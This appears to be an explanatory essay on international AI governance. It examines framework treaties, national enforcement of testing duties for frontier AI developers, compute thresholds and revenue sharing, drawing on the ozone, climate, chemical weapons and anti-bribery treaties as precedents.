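# Framework treaties on AI with national enforcement and revenue sharing: design and feasibility

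## Why AI raises questions that national law cannot settle alone

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Researchers and diplomats have proposed using one to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and two ideas recur in their proposals. The first is that each state would hold its own AI developers to standards agreed by all the members, and the second is that part of the money AI earns would go to other countries. As of December 2026, no treaty in force does either for the companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. What there is to study is therefore mostly proposed designs and older treaties in other fields. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's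 *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Three imaginary countries illustrate the arguments. Country A hosts the leading AI developer, Country B hosts its closest rival, and Country C has no frontier developer and only buys AI. Most of the world is in something like C's position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess frontier models.

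### Harm that crosses borders

An AI law passed by C's parliament will bind people and companies in C, but it will have little power over a training run in A, or over a criminal in a fourth country who uses A's model to attack a hospital in C. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail even inside the state that passes it, because people can buy AI products from abroad and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders.

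Software flaws are a good current example. The UN panel reported that, within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, new models found many previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. They also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which is used worldwide to process video. Programs like these run in C as well as in A. The developers gave only selected partners access to the models so that defenders could start patching. That was probably sensible, but private companies made the decision, and a government in C's position could only wait for the patches.

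Testing in A may also miss what goes wrong in C. The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gave the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

The problem is harder with open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model after publishing it. The panel rated the developer's ability to limit misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none", compared with "maximum but currently insufficient" for a model that stays on the company's own servers. If B's developer publishes a dangerous model, A's strict law for its own developer does not protect A from it, so one permissive country is enough to expose the others.

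This seems the hardest argument for international rules to rebut, although the size of the risk is uncertain. AI that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders find and fix them. The panel reported that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel also thought that AI is lowering the expertise needed to attack with biological weapons, but called the actual extent of the risk poorly understood.

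### Pressure to weaken the rules

Suppose country A makes its developer test every new model for three months before release. If country B has the same rule, both developers wait and the gap between them stays the same. If B has no such rule, A's developer loses three months of its lead and will complain to A's ministers. B's ministers can foresee the same problem if they require testing and A does not. Both governments might prefer that everyone tests rather than nobody, and still end up with no testing in either country.

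Ho and colleagues thought the geopolitical rewards of AI would make states reluctant to regulate it properly. They noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023, and thought this pressure might grow as the technology improved. The UN panel likewise wrote that shared standards could help avoid a "race to the bottom" among companies and countries.

Has it happened? The evidence here is thinner than the logic. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, recorded two decisions that fit the story. The European Union put off the obligations for high-risk systems in its AI Act by 16 months. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.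 But a government can delay a rule because it isn't ready, or reject licensing because it dislikes licensing, and neither decision shows that fear of a rival was the cause. (The EU's own delegate warned of a race to the bottom at a UN meeting in Geneva that July.)

Country A also has its own reasons to regulate, since a serious accident at its developer could well hurt Country A first. So competition probably delays and weakens national rules without removing them. A treaty could give Country A some assurance about Country B.

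Common rules also have commercial benefits. Ho and colleagues pointed out that developers may refuse to export to countries whose regulation is inconsistent or unsuitable, because compliance costs money and they worry about misuse and theft. A single standard would give A's developer more customers and C more choice.

### Where the gains go

According to the UN panel's July 2026 report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. These supercomputers are large clusters of specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13.

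Newer estimates also show AI computing power concentrated in the United States, though they measure slightly different things. The United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share was about 10% by computing power but about 18% by number of chips, because its chips are weaker on average. The gap looks wider among the largest data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 largest, though those 60 hold only about 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide.

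The link between computing power and income needs to be justified. The UN panel argued that a concentrated market lets firms earn rents by charging more than competition would allow, and that countries relying on taxes on wages may lose revenue if AI moves production from labour to capital owned elsewhere.

Suppose a company in C employs 60 people in customer support at $10,000 a year each, and C taxes both wages and profits at 20%. The wage bill is $600,000, so C collects $120,000. The company then replaces all 60 people with a model from A that costs $200,000 a year. Its profit rises by $400,000, on which C collects $80,000. C therefore loses $40,000 a year in tax revenue, and 60 people need new jobs. If A's developer has few competitors and charges $500,000 instead, the company still saves money by buying the model. But its profit rises by only $100,000, so C collects $20,000 and loses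 $100,000 a year, while most of the gain goes to A.

Whether this will happen on a large scale is an open question, so nobody can yet estimate the sum that a treaty on shared proceeds would divide. The panel cited forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, but also a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while labour's share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. Evidence on jobs is just as mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

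C also has some choice. In a November 2026 brief, the UN panel advised that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models to local needs or build narrower models of their own (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). A company in C that runs a downloaded model pays for chips and staff but can avoid the fee to A's developer. If a treaty restricted open-weight models for safety reasons, because nobody can recall them, it might also close C's cheapest way out of dependence.

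### What it means for a state to agree

News reports use the word "signed" for agreements of very different legal weight. Signature is a state representative's endorsement of a treaty's text. For most important treaties, it does not yet oblige the state to carry out the terms, only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after approval at home, often by parliament. Entry into force is when the treaty begins to bind, commonly once a set number of states have ratified it. A party is a state or organisation that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force. A non-binding agreement is a political promise, and a government that breaks it may lose trust but violates no law.

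Signing an international agreement on AI does not necessarily bind a country in law. Tanner and colleagues reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. We cannot infer from the signatures how many have ratified it. The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Its declaration is non-binding, so signatories do not need to ratify it and cannot legally breach it.

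States also have options short of a new treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists several, including applying existing international law to AI, adapting existing organisations, and letting one country's regulation spread to others. The last is a serious alternative to a treaty. If a large market sets a standard, foreign developers must meet it to sell there, and some will find it easier to meet it everywhere. This is usually called the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence. C's market is too small to have this effect, however. The effect also brings poorer countries no money, and Okolo and Raji (2026) argued in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that it pushes them towards rules that overlook their own priorities.

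### Two bargains

Setting common standards and sharing proceeds are separate agreements. To set common standards, each state promises to apply agreed rules to AI developers through its own law. To share proceeds, states that earn a lot from AI pass on some of it, as money or in another form. States could agree on testing rules without sharing any proceeds, or pay into a fund for other states without requiring developers to test anything.

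Both kinds of arrangement exist in other fields. Through the International Civil Aviation Organization, states agree on safety standards and apply them to their own airlines, without requiring the airlines to share ticket revenue. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria finances health programmes in poorer countries but does not regulate drug companies. Ho and colleagues used each as a precedent for a different institution.

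The two bargains might be combined because access to AI and its benefits could persuade states to join a system of rules, an idea that Ho and colleagues suggested but called speculative. A and B have some need for C to join, because a developer could otherwise, in principle, move its training there to escape the rules. Many governments also seem to care more about the second bargain. Tanner and colleagues reported that in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking doesn't show what any government would trade for what, but it suggests that C would be hard to persuade to join a treaty containing only safety duties.

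However, a combined treaty gives everyone more to object to. A legislature in A that would accept testing might reject the whole treaty because of the payments.

### What A, B and C want

A's government wants B's developer to face the same tests as its own developer, so that A doesn't lose its lead by being cautious. It would also like one set of rules for its exports. It fears most that it will keep the promise while B secretly breaks it, and it also worries that foreign inspectors will take its developer's secrets. If proceeds are shared, A is the obvious payer, and it will ask what it gets in return. It can also walk away more easily than the others, since it has the best models and can bargain with buyers one at a time.

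The timing of the rules matters greatly to B, because a training limit that A's developer has already exceeded would keep B in second place permanently. B's government will suspect that this is the limit's purpose. It wants to help write the standards before A's practices become the default, and it may also want access to chips that A's export controls deny it. Inspection looks like espionage to B, as it does to A. If B's developer attracts users by releasing its model weights for free, as the Chinese developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have, a ban on open-weight release would hurt B more than A. B also does not want its payments set at a level meant for the leading country.

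C's government wants money, computing power or cheap access, along with prompt warning when something goes wrong at a developer abroad. It also wants a supply that A cannot cut off in a quarrel, a danger the UN panel described as the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". And it wants a say in the rules. The panel cited a UN count showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. C fears a treaty that A and B write for themselves. C might adopt standards that its regulators cannot afford to check, only for A and B to cite those standards as grounds for refusing to sell to it, while the promised payments never come. Its ministers could therefore reasonably ask to see the payment rules before they ratify the safety rules.

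## Framework treaties: general duties first, details later

C wants to see the payment rules first, but those may take years. A framework treaty, or framework convention, lets A, B and C commit to something sooner. The states start by agreeing on a goal, general duties and a standing body for further talks. They write the precise duties in later agreements, called protocols, and each state decides which protocols to join.

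### What makes a treaty a framework

The legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, define a framework convention as a treaty that sets out duties and the means of carrying them out only in general terms, leaving later protocols to specify both. Membership is usually open to many states. Each party owes its duties regardless of what the others do, which won't reassure a state that others won't cheat.

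The first treaty normally sets an objective and some broad commitments, and creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which is a recurring meeting of all the member governments. The broad commitments are legally binding, so a party that promised to "take measures" against dangerous AI and then did nothing would be in breach. It would be harder to accuse a party that had taken even a minor step, such as publishing a leaflet.

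Before signing a comprehensive treaty, A, B and C would have to settle which models it covers, what tests developers must run and who checks the results. A declaration, such as the one governments issued at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, may use the same general language as a framework treaty, but it is not binding.

A bilateral deal can bind only the two states that sign it. If state A agreed on testing with B and on cheap access to models with C, B and C would owe each other nothing. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer for the point that a framework limits a state's freedom to pick its negotiating partners issue by issue, which assures the other states of a place in future talks. C has little to bargain with on its own, so it may value that place more than anything in the framework's first text.

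### How the ozone and climate treaties filled in

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but they did not limit any chemicals. The limits came in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required industrial countries, from mid-1998, to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

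The protocol also has an unusual procedure, set out in Article 2, for adjusting the limits on chemicals it already covers. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. No party has to ratify it. The parties used this procedure in 1990 to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996.

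The procedure does not cover new chemicals. The parties needed a formal amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and such an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

The climate regime began in the same way, with a general convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries, but only up to 2012. In December 2012, the parties agreed in Doha on limits for 2013 to 2020. Kyoto had no equivalent of the Montreal procedure, so three-quarters of the parties had to formally accept the new limits. The limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. Putting the limits in an annex, as people often recommend for flexibility, made little difference because changing the annex took almost as much work as changing the treaty.

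With the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped negotiating emissions targets with each other. Each party sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet the target.

### The case for a framework convention on AI, and the case against

Villalobos and Maas compare a framework with a "piecemeal" approach, in which states write a separate treaty for each problem, with no process for adding to it. They worry that this would produce two rival regimes. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while a group of developing countries, perhaps led by China, agreed on benefit sharing and strict limits on risk. A and B, the two countries that most need common rules, would then be in different groups and have none. A framework could start with vague duties on both subjects and leave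 the details to later protocols, such as one on safety testing.

Uncertainty is another reason to leave the details until later. Early on, regulators can still steer a new technology but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to steer. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Villalobos and Maas argue that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could fix poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. General duties also tend to set a minimum, so a cautious government can adopt stricter rules at home.

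But the general duties, meant as a minimum, can end up being all that states accept. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames slow emissions cuts on the climate convention's lack of concrete duties, and they think some AI risks may be more immediate than climate change or harder to repair. States might ratify the framework but refuse the protocols, or join different protocols, which would still leave the rules fragmented. At worst, the treaty would create the illusion of regulation and crowd out better alternatives.

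Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, has detailed rules on transport but left liability for accidents to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but twenty years later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force. For AI, Villalobos and Maas would add a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. They would also include economic rewards for compliance and, from the start, basic verification, which the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol.

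The hybrid seems the right idea, but it needs hard rules that states already accept, and there is little evidence that such rules exist. Villalobos and Maas cite UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 in favour of AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but no government would oppose that, so the resolutions are weak evidence of agreement on hard rules. Their suggested prohibitions include highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, which could cover what A's and B's developers are trying to build. A duty to report serious incidents to the other parties looks like an easier place to start. Fixed dates for negotiation would help less than they appear to, because states can negotiate without reaching agreement. For decades, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but they still have nuclear weapons.

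### The Council of Europe convention

One framework treaty on AI already exists, though it isn't yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The preamble refers to the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

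Parties to the convention must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include measures to assess and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also give people a way to complain about violations of their rights, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. Because the text says "maintain", a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may not need to pass new ones. Villalobos and Maas judged that the duties mostly repeat established international rules. The convention has no compute threshold, no special duties for frontier developers and no provision for sharing the proceeds of AI.

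The convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks, and it declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change this declaration at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, contains three declarations. Norway chose to apply the convention's duties to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, which is a detailed law, but the EU can change it, as it did when it delayed the high-risk obligations.

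The exemptions are wide. Suppose A's developer trains a model that is good at breaking into computers, and A's intelligence service is the first customer. A need not apply the convention to the service's work if that work protects national security, although A must still respect international law. The convention also excludes all national defence, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not cover much of what a frontier developer does before a release.

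A conference of the parties will follow up on the treaty, and can make recommendations, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Council of Europe expects the conference to determine how far governments are carrying out the treaty, but the reports will come from those same governments. The articles on the conference give it no power to inspect a developer or penalise a party.

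The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed no other ratifications and 21 signatures (20 states and the EU). The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, and none of the EU's members has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If four more signatories, including three of these states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

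Countries like C may find it hard to join. A state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the drafting can join only if it is invited, and every existing party must consent to the invitation, according to a Council of Europe note (2025). China is in the same position. Villalobos and Maas recall that India stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention partly because it had no role in the negotiations. So although the AI convention has the form of a framework, it is poorly suited to be the bridge between rival groups that they hope for.

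### Where to put a number that will go out of date

Suppose A, B and C agree that developers must test their most capable models before release. They then have to specify which models those are. Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the examples of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework.

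The higher figure already looks out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, concluded that a rule relying on 10^26 alone can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

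A treaty's computation threshold becomes outdated mainly because training methods improve. Suppose these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, or one 27th as much. If the treaty took three years to enter into force, its threshold would already be 27 times too high.

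A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As developers use more computation, models that are no longer remarkable exceed it too. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exclude more of the efficient models that worry McCandlish. No single threshold solves both problems, which supports the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) to update thresholds and combine them with other measures.

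If the three countries write 10^26 into the treaty itself, each knows exactly what it is agreeing to, and B cannot quietly relax the rule. But to lower the number, they would need an amendment that each country must ratify, and the Doha limits took eight years to enter into force that way.

They could instead require tests for "highly capable models" and let each country set the compute threshold in its own law. Country A could then lower its threshold within months. But if A chose 10^25 operations and country B stayed at 10^26, a training run of 5 × 10^25 would require testing in A but not in B, and the treaty would have failed in its main purpose. National rules can also disappear quickly. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, about four months after issuing it.

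An annex with a Montreal-style procedure looks better than either. Under the treaty, each party would have to make its developers test every model that meets the criteria in the annex. The conference of the parties could change those criteria by a vote that binds all parties, and any country could set stricter criteria at home.

States would find it hard to agree on the voting rule. B will suspect A of planning to keep B in second place, and both will worry that a hundred countries without a frontier developer could outvote them. The drafters could copy Montreal's double majority and require a majority of the states that host frontier developers as well as a majority of the rest. With only A and B in the first group, a majority means both, so either could block any change. They probably wouldn't join without that power.

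The drafters should not copy Montreal's restriction to items already on the list, which would let the conference move the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 but not replace computation with a different measure. Anthropic's figures suggest that computation is becoming a worse guide to ability, but no replacement is ready. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The conference will therefore need the power to change the measure as well as the number, though legislatures may dislike ratifying a rule that a conference can later rewrite without them.

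### Do frameworks just postpone the hard commitments?

The record of earlier framework conventions partly supports the critics. Villalobos and Maas counted the years from when several of these conventions entered into force to when their later agreements did. The Kyoto Protocol took 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took 22. After the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Cartagena Protocol on the safety of genetically modified organisms took 10 years, and the Nagoya Protocol on sharing the benefits from genetic resources took 21. The sharing rules therefore arrived 11 years after the safety rules, which should worry C's ministers.

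The best reply to the objection that framework treaties cause delay is that states choose them when they already disagree, and the disagreement causes the delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the need for a framework as a sign of political stalemate. If states had sought a comprehensive climate treaty in 1992, it might have taken just as long or never have existed. Framework treaties can also be quick to produce detailed rules. In the ozone regime, governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after the Vienna Convention, and the protocol entered into force less than four months after the convention did.

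The reply is convincing about the cause of delay but less reassuring about AI. Ozone negotiators had advantages besides the form of their treaty. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after states signed the convention. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them could hope to sell the substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members comply. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no substitute to sell. Their governments also see the technology as a source of national power, which makes AI look more like fossil fuels than like CFCs.

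A threshold can go out of date in two or three years, so even a five-year wait would be long. A framework on AI is therefore worth having mainly if the first text contains some firm duties, such as incident reporting, and an annex that the parties can change quickly. Otherwise A and B could sign, point to their signatures and carry on as before.

C would need a further safeguard against waiting 11 extra years for its share. It could insist that the safety protocol enter into force only on the same day as the payment protocol. That would stop A from taking the safety protocol and delaying the payment protocol. But it would also let any government that dislikes the payments hold up the safety rules.

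## National enforcement: how a treaty duty reaches a company

Suppose A, B and C settle these quarrels and adopt a safety protocol. Its main rule requires each party to ensure that its developers have every frontier model independently tested before release. Only states can join the protocol, so A's developer is not a party to it. A's government has to turn the rule into something the company must obey, and part of the rule can be left out at every step.

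### From the treaty text to the courtroom

A's legislature starts by passing a statute that defines a frontier model, decides who counts as an independent tester and sets a penalty for skipping the test. The statute also has to define "release", which is harder than it looks. If release means sale to the public, the developer could finish a model in January and, without any test, legally let its own staff use it until September to write code and design the next model.

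A regulator then needs staff who understand the models, and a legal right to enter the company's offices and examine its records. If inspectors find an untested release, the regulator can order the company to withdraw the model or pay a penalty. The company can appeal to a court, which may read the statute more narrowly than the regulator does. In 2014, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle. The court decided that Congress had not meant the chemical weapons statute, under which she was convicted, to cover such a local crime.

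If the developer breaks A's law, A has not necessarily broken the protocol. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted states' similar duty to "ensure" that the companies they sponsor follow the rules on seabed mining. They decided that a state must pass suitable laws and supervise the companies properly, but is not automatically liable for everything a company does. On that reading, if A's developer released an untested model, B would have no complaint against A unless A had been careless.

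Treaties usually leave it to governments to enforce rules on companies. A treaty could in principle bind companies directly, as the Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court try individuals for war crimes, but states have rarely given an international body that kind of power over businesses.

Countries also differ in how a ratified treaty takes effect in domestic law. In the Netherlands, courts can apply a treaty provision directly if it is precise enough to bind everyone. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. American courts treat some treaties as "self-executing", meaning that they work as law without a statute, but require a statute for others. In 2004, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners and must review their cases. The Supreme Court accepted in 2008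 that this ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that American courts could not enforce it without a statute, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

The testing rule would probably need a statute in each of the three countries. The rule doesn't specify who may test or what the penalty is, and a court can hardly punish a company for an offence that no law defines.

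### Chemical weapons: national laws backed by inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties, also reaches ordinary companies. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty prohibits states from doing. It must make violations a crime, including when its nationals commit them abroad. It must also have a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body.

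Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. A factory that makes 12 tonnes of it a year must, under national law, report this to the national authority, which passes the figure to the OPCW. Because 12 tonnes is above the treaty's 10-tonne threshold for inspection, the OPCW may send inspectors, and national law requires the factory to let them in.

Governments were slow to pass these laws. In 2003, six years after the convention entered into force, only about a third of the parties had laws covering all the basic measures. The OPCW then began a campaign to set deadlines and help governments draft the laws. By about 2020, the share had reached roughly 60%, while another fifth of the parties had partial laws and nearly a fifth had reported none. Many of the countries without laws have little chemical industry, which makes the gap less alarming. But the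 United States was late too. It ratified the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the statute 18 months later, and inspectors did not visit American chemical plants until 2000.

The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023. But national laws did little to restrain governments that wanted to use such weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

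*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the Chemical Weapons Convention among five security agreements that might hold lessons for AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the OPCW, which implements the convention, is worried about AI tools that help people design harmful chemicals but cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations. Compelling the company would require a new duty in national law.

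### Foreign bribery: national laws backed by peer review

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not send inspectors to companies to enforce its 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention. The United States had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977 and wanted the governments of their foreign competitors to do the same, much as A wants B's developer to face the same tests. Some of those governments had actively helped bribers. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999.

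Under the convention, each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official. Officials from two other member countries then examine its laws, and in later rounds they visit the country to question prosecutors, judges and companies about actual cases. All members discuss the report, and the country under review cannot block it.

Every party to the bribery convention has passed a law to implement it. That is a better record than the chemical weapons convention's, though the bribery convention has only 46 parties. Enforcement has been much less consistent. By the end of 2018, authorities had punished roughly 600 people and 200 companies, but nearly half of the parties had never punished anyone. In 2022, the campaign group Transparency International judged that only two of 47 major exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing their laws.

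B would therefore learn very little about how A treats its developer by counting A's laws. The number of models that A's regulator has tested, delayed or refused would be more informative, and peer reviewers could ask for those figures without seeing model weights.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a similar division of labour for frontier AI, with common rules that each state enforces. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would apply to any model above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, would set and revise the threshold. The proposal gives no figure, but the thresholds in several earlier proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so none exceeds the EU's.

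The institutes or other public bodies would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Testing would start earlier than the pre-release test that A, B and C agreed on, which would close the gap between January and September. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and how it handles risk, since those audits are less likely to need sensitive information. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much each customer uses, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a large training run.

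If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal leaves it unclear who has the power to stop development. Its summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", while its detailed terms make the states responsible for enforcing any pause. The difference would matter if A's institute called for a pause and A's president refused.

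The proposal also doesn't settle what happens when an institute is unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable. It puts the burden of proof on developers, who must convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause applies only once an institute has determined that it is unacceptable. Many models could fall in between, because testing is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty would have to set a default, and the safer one is for development to wait until the institute is satisfied.

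The treaty would ideally cover public and military models as well as private ones. Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, which would give both a reason to accept such limits (continued in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, 2026).

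Whether that argument persuades a government to enforce its own promise depends on what it could gain by cheating. Suppose joint testing is worth 3 points to country A, a race without tests is worth 1, and testing alone is worth 0. If racing while country B tests is worth 2, A will test as long as it trusts B to do the same. If it is worth 4, A does better by racing whatever B does, even though both countries would prefer joint testing to a race.

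### The national laws that a treaty could build on

None of the main laws in force in December 2026 contains quite the rule that A, B and C agreed.

| Law or proposal | Status | Testing before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must evaluate the most capable models | European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required, but developers must publish safety plans | None |
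| China's generative AI measures | In force | Security assessment of many services open to the public | Regulators can suspend a service |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary government access | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in Congress | Government evaluations, without binding safety standards | New federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval required | New federal regulator |
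| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | New federal regulator |

The EU has the most complete set of duties. Developers of models above its compute threshold must look for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can evaluate the models themselves, though a voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators, with exceptions.

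Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is far lower, at $1 million per violation, and a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 used the same figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If A's developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, it takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while a 3% fine would cost it $1.5 billion.

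China's rules come closest to a compulsory check before release, since regulators review many chatbots before they open to the public. But regulators check largely for political and other unlawful content, and they do not review models that a company uses only internally. B could keep this system and claim to comply with the protocol without ever testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

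Federal practice in the United States is stricter than the written rules. Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary scheme for early government access and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Ten days after the order, the government made two of the most capable American models go offline worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

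*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It describes the licences in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The existing practice is not much use to B because it depends on White House pressure, which could end quickly and privately, whereas B can read an American statute and complain if Congress repeals it.

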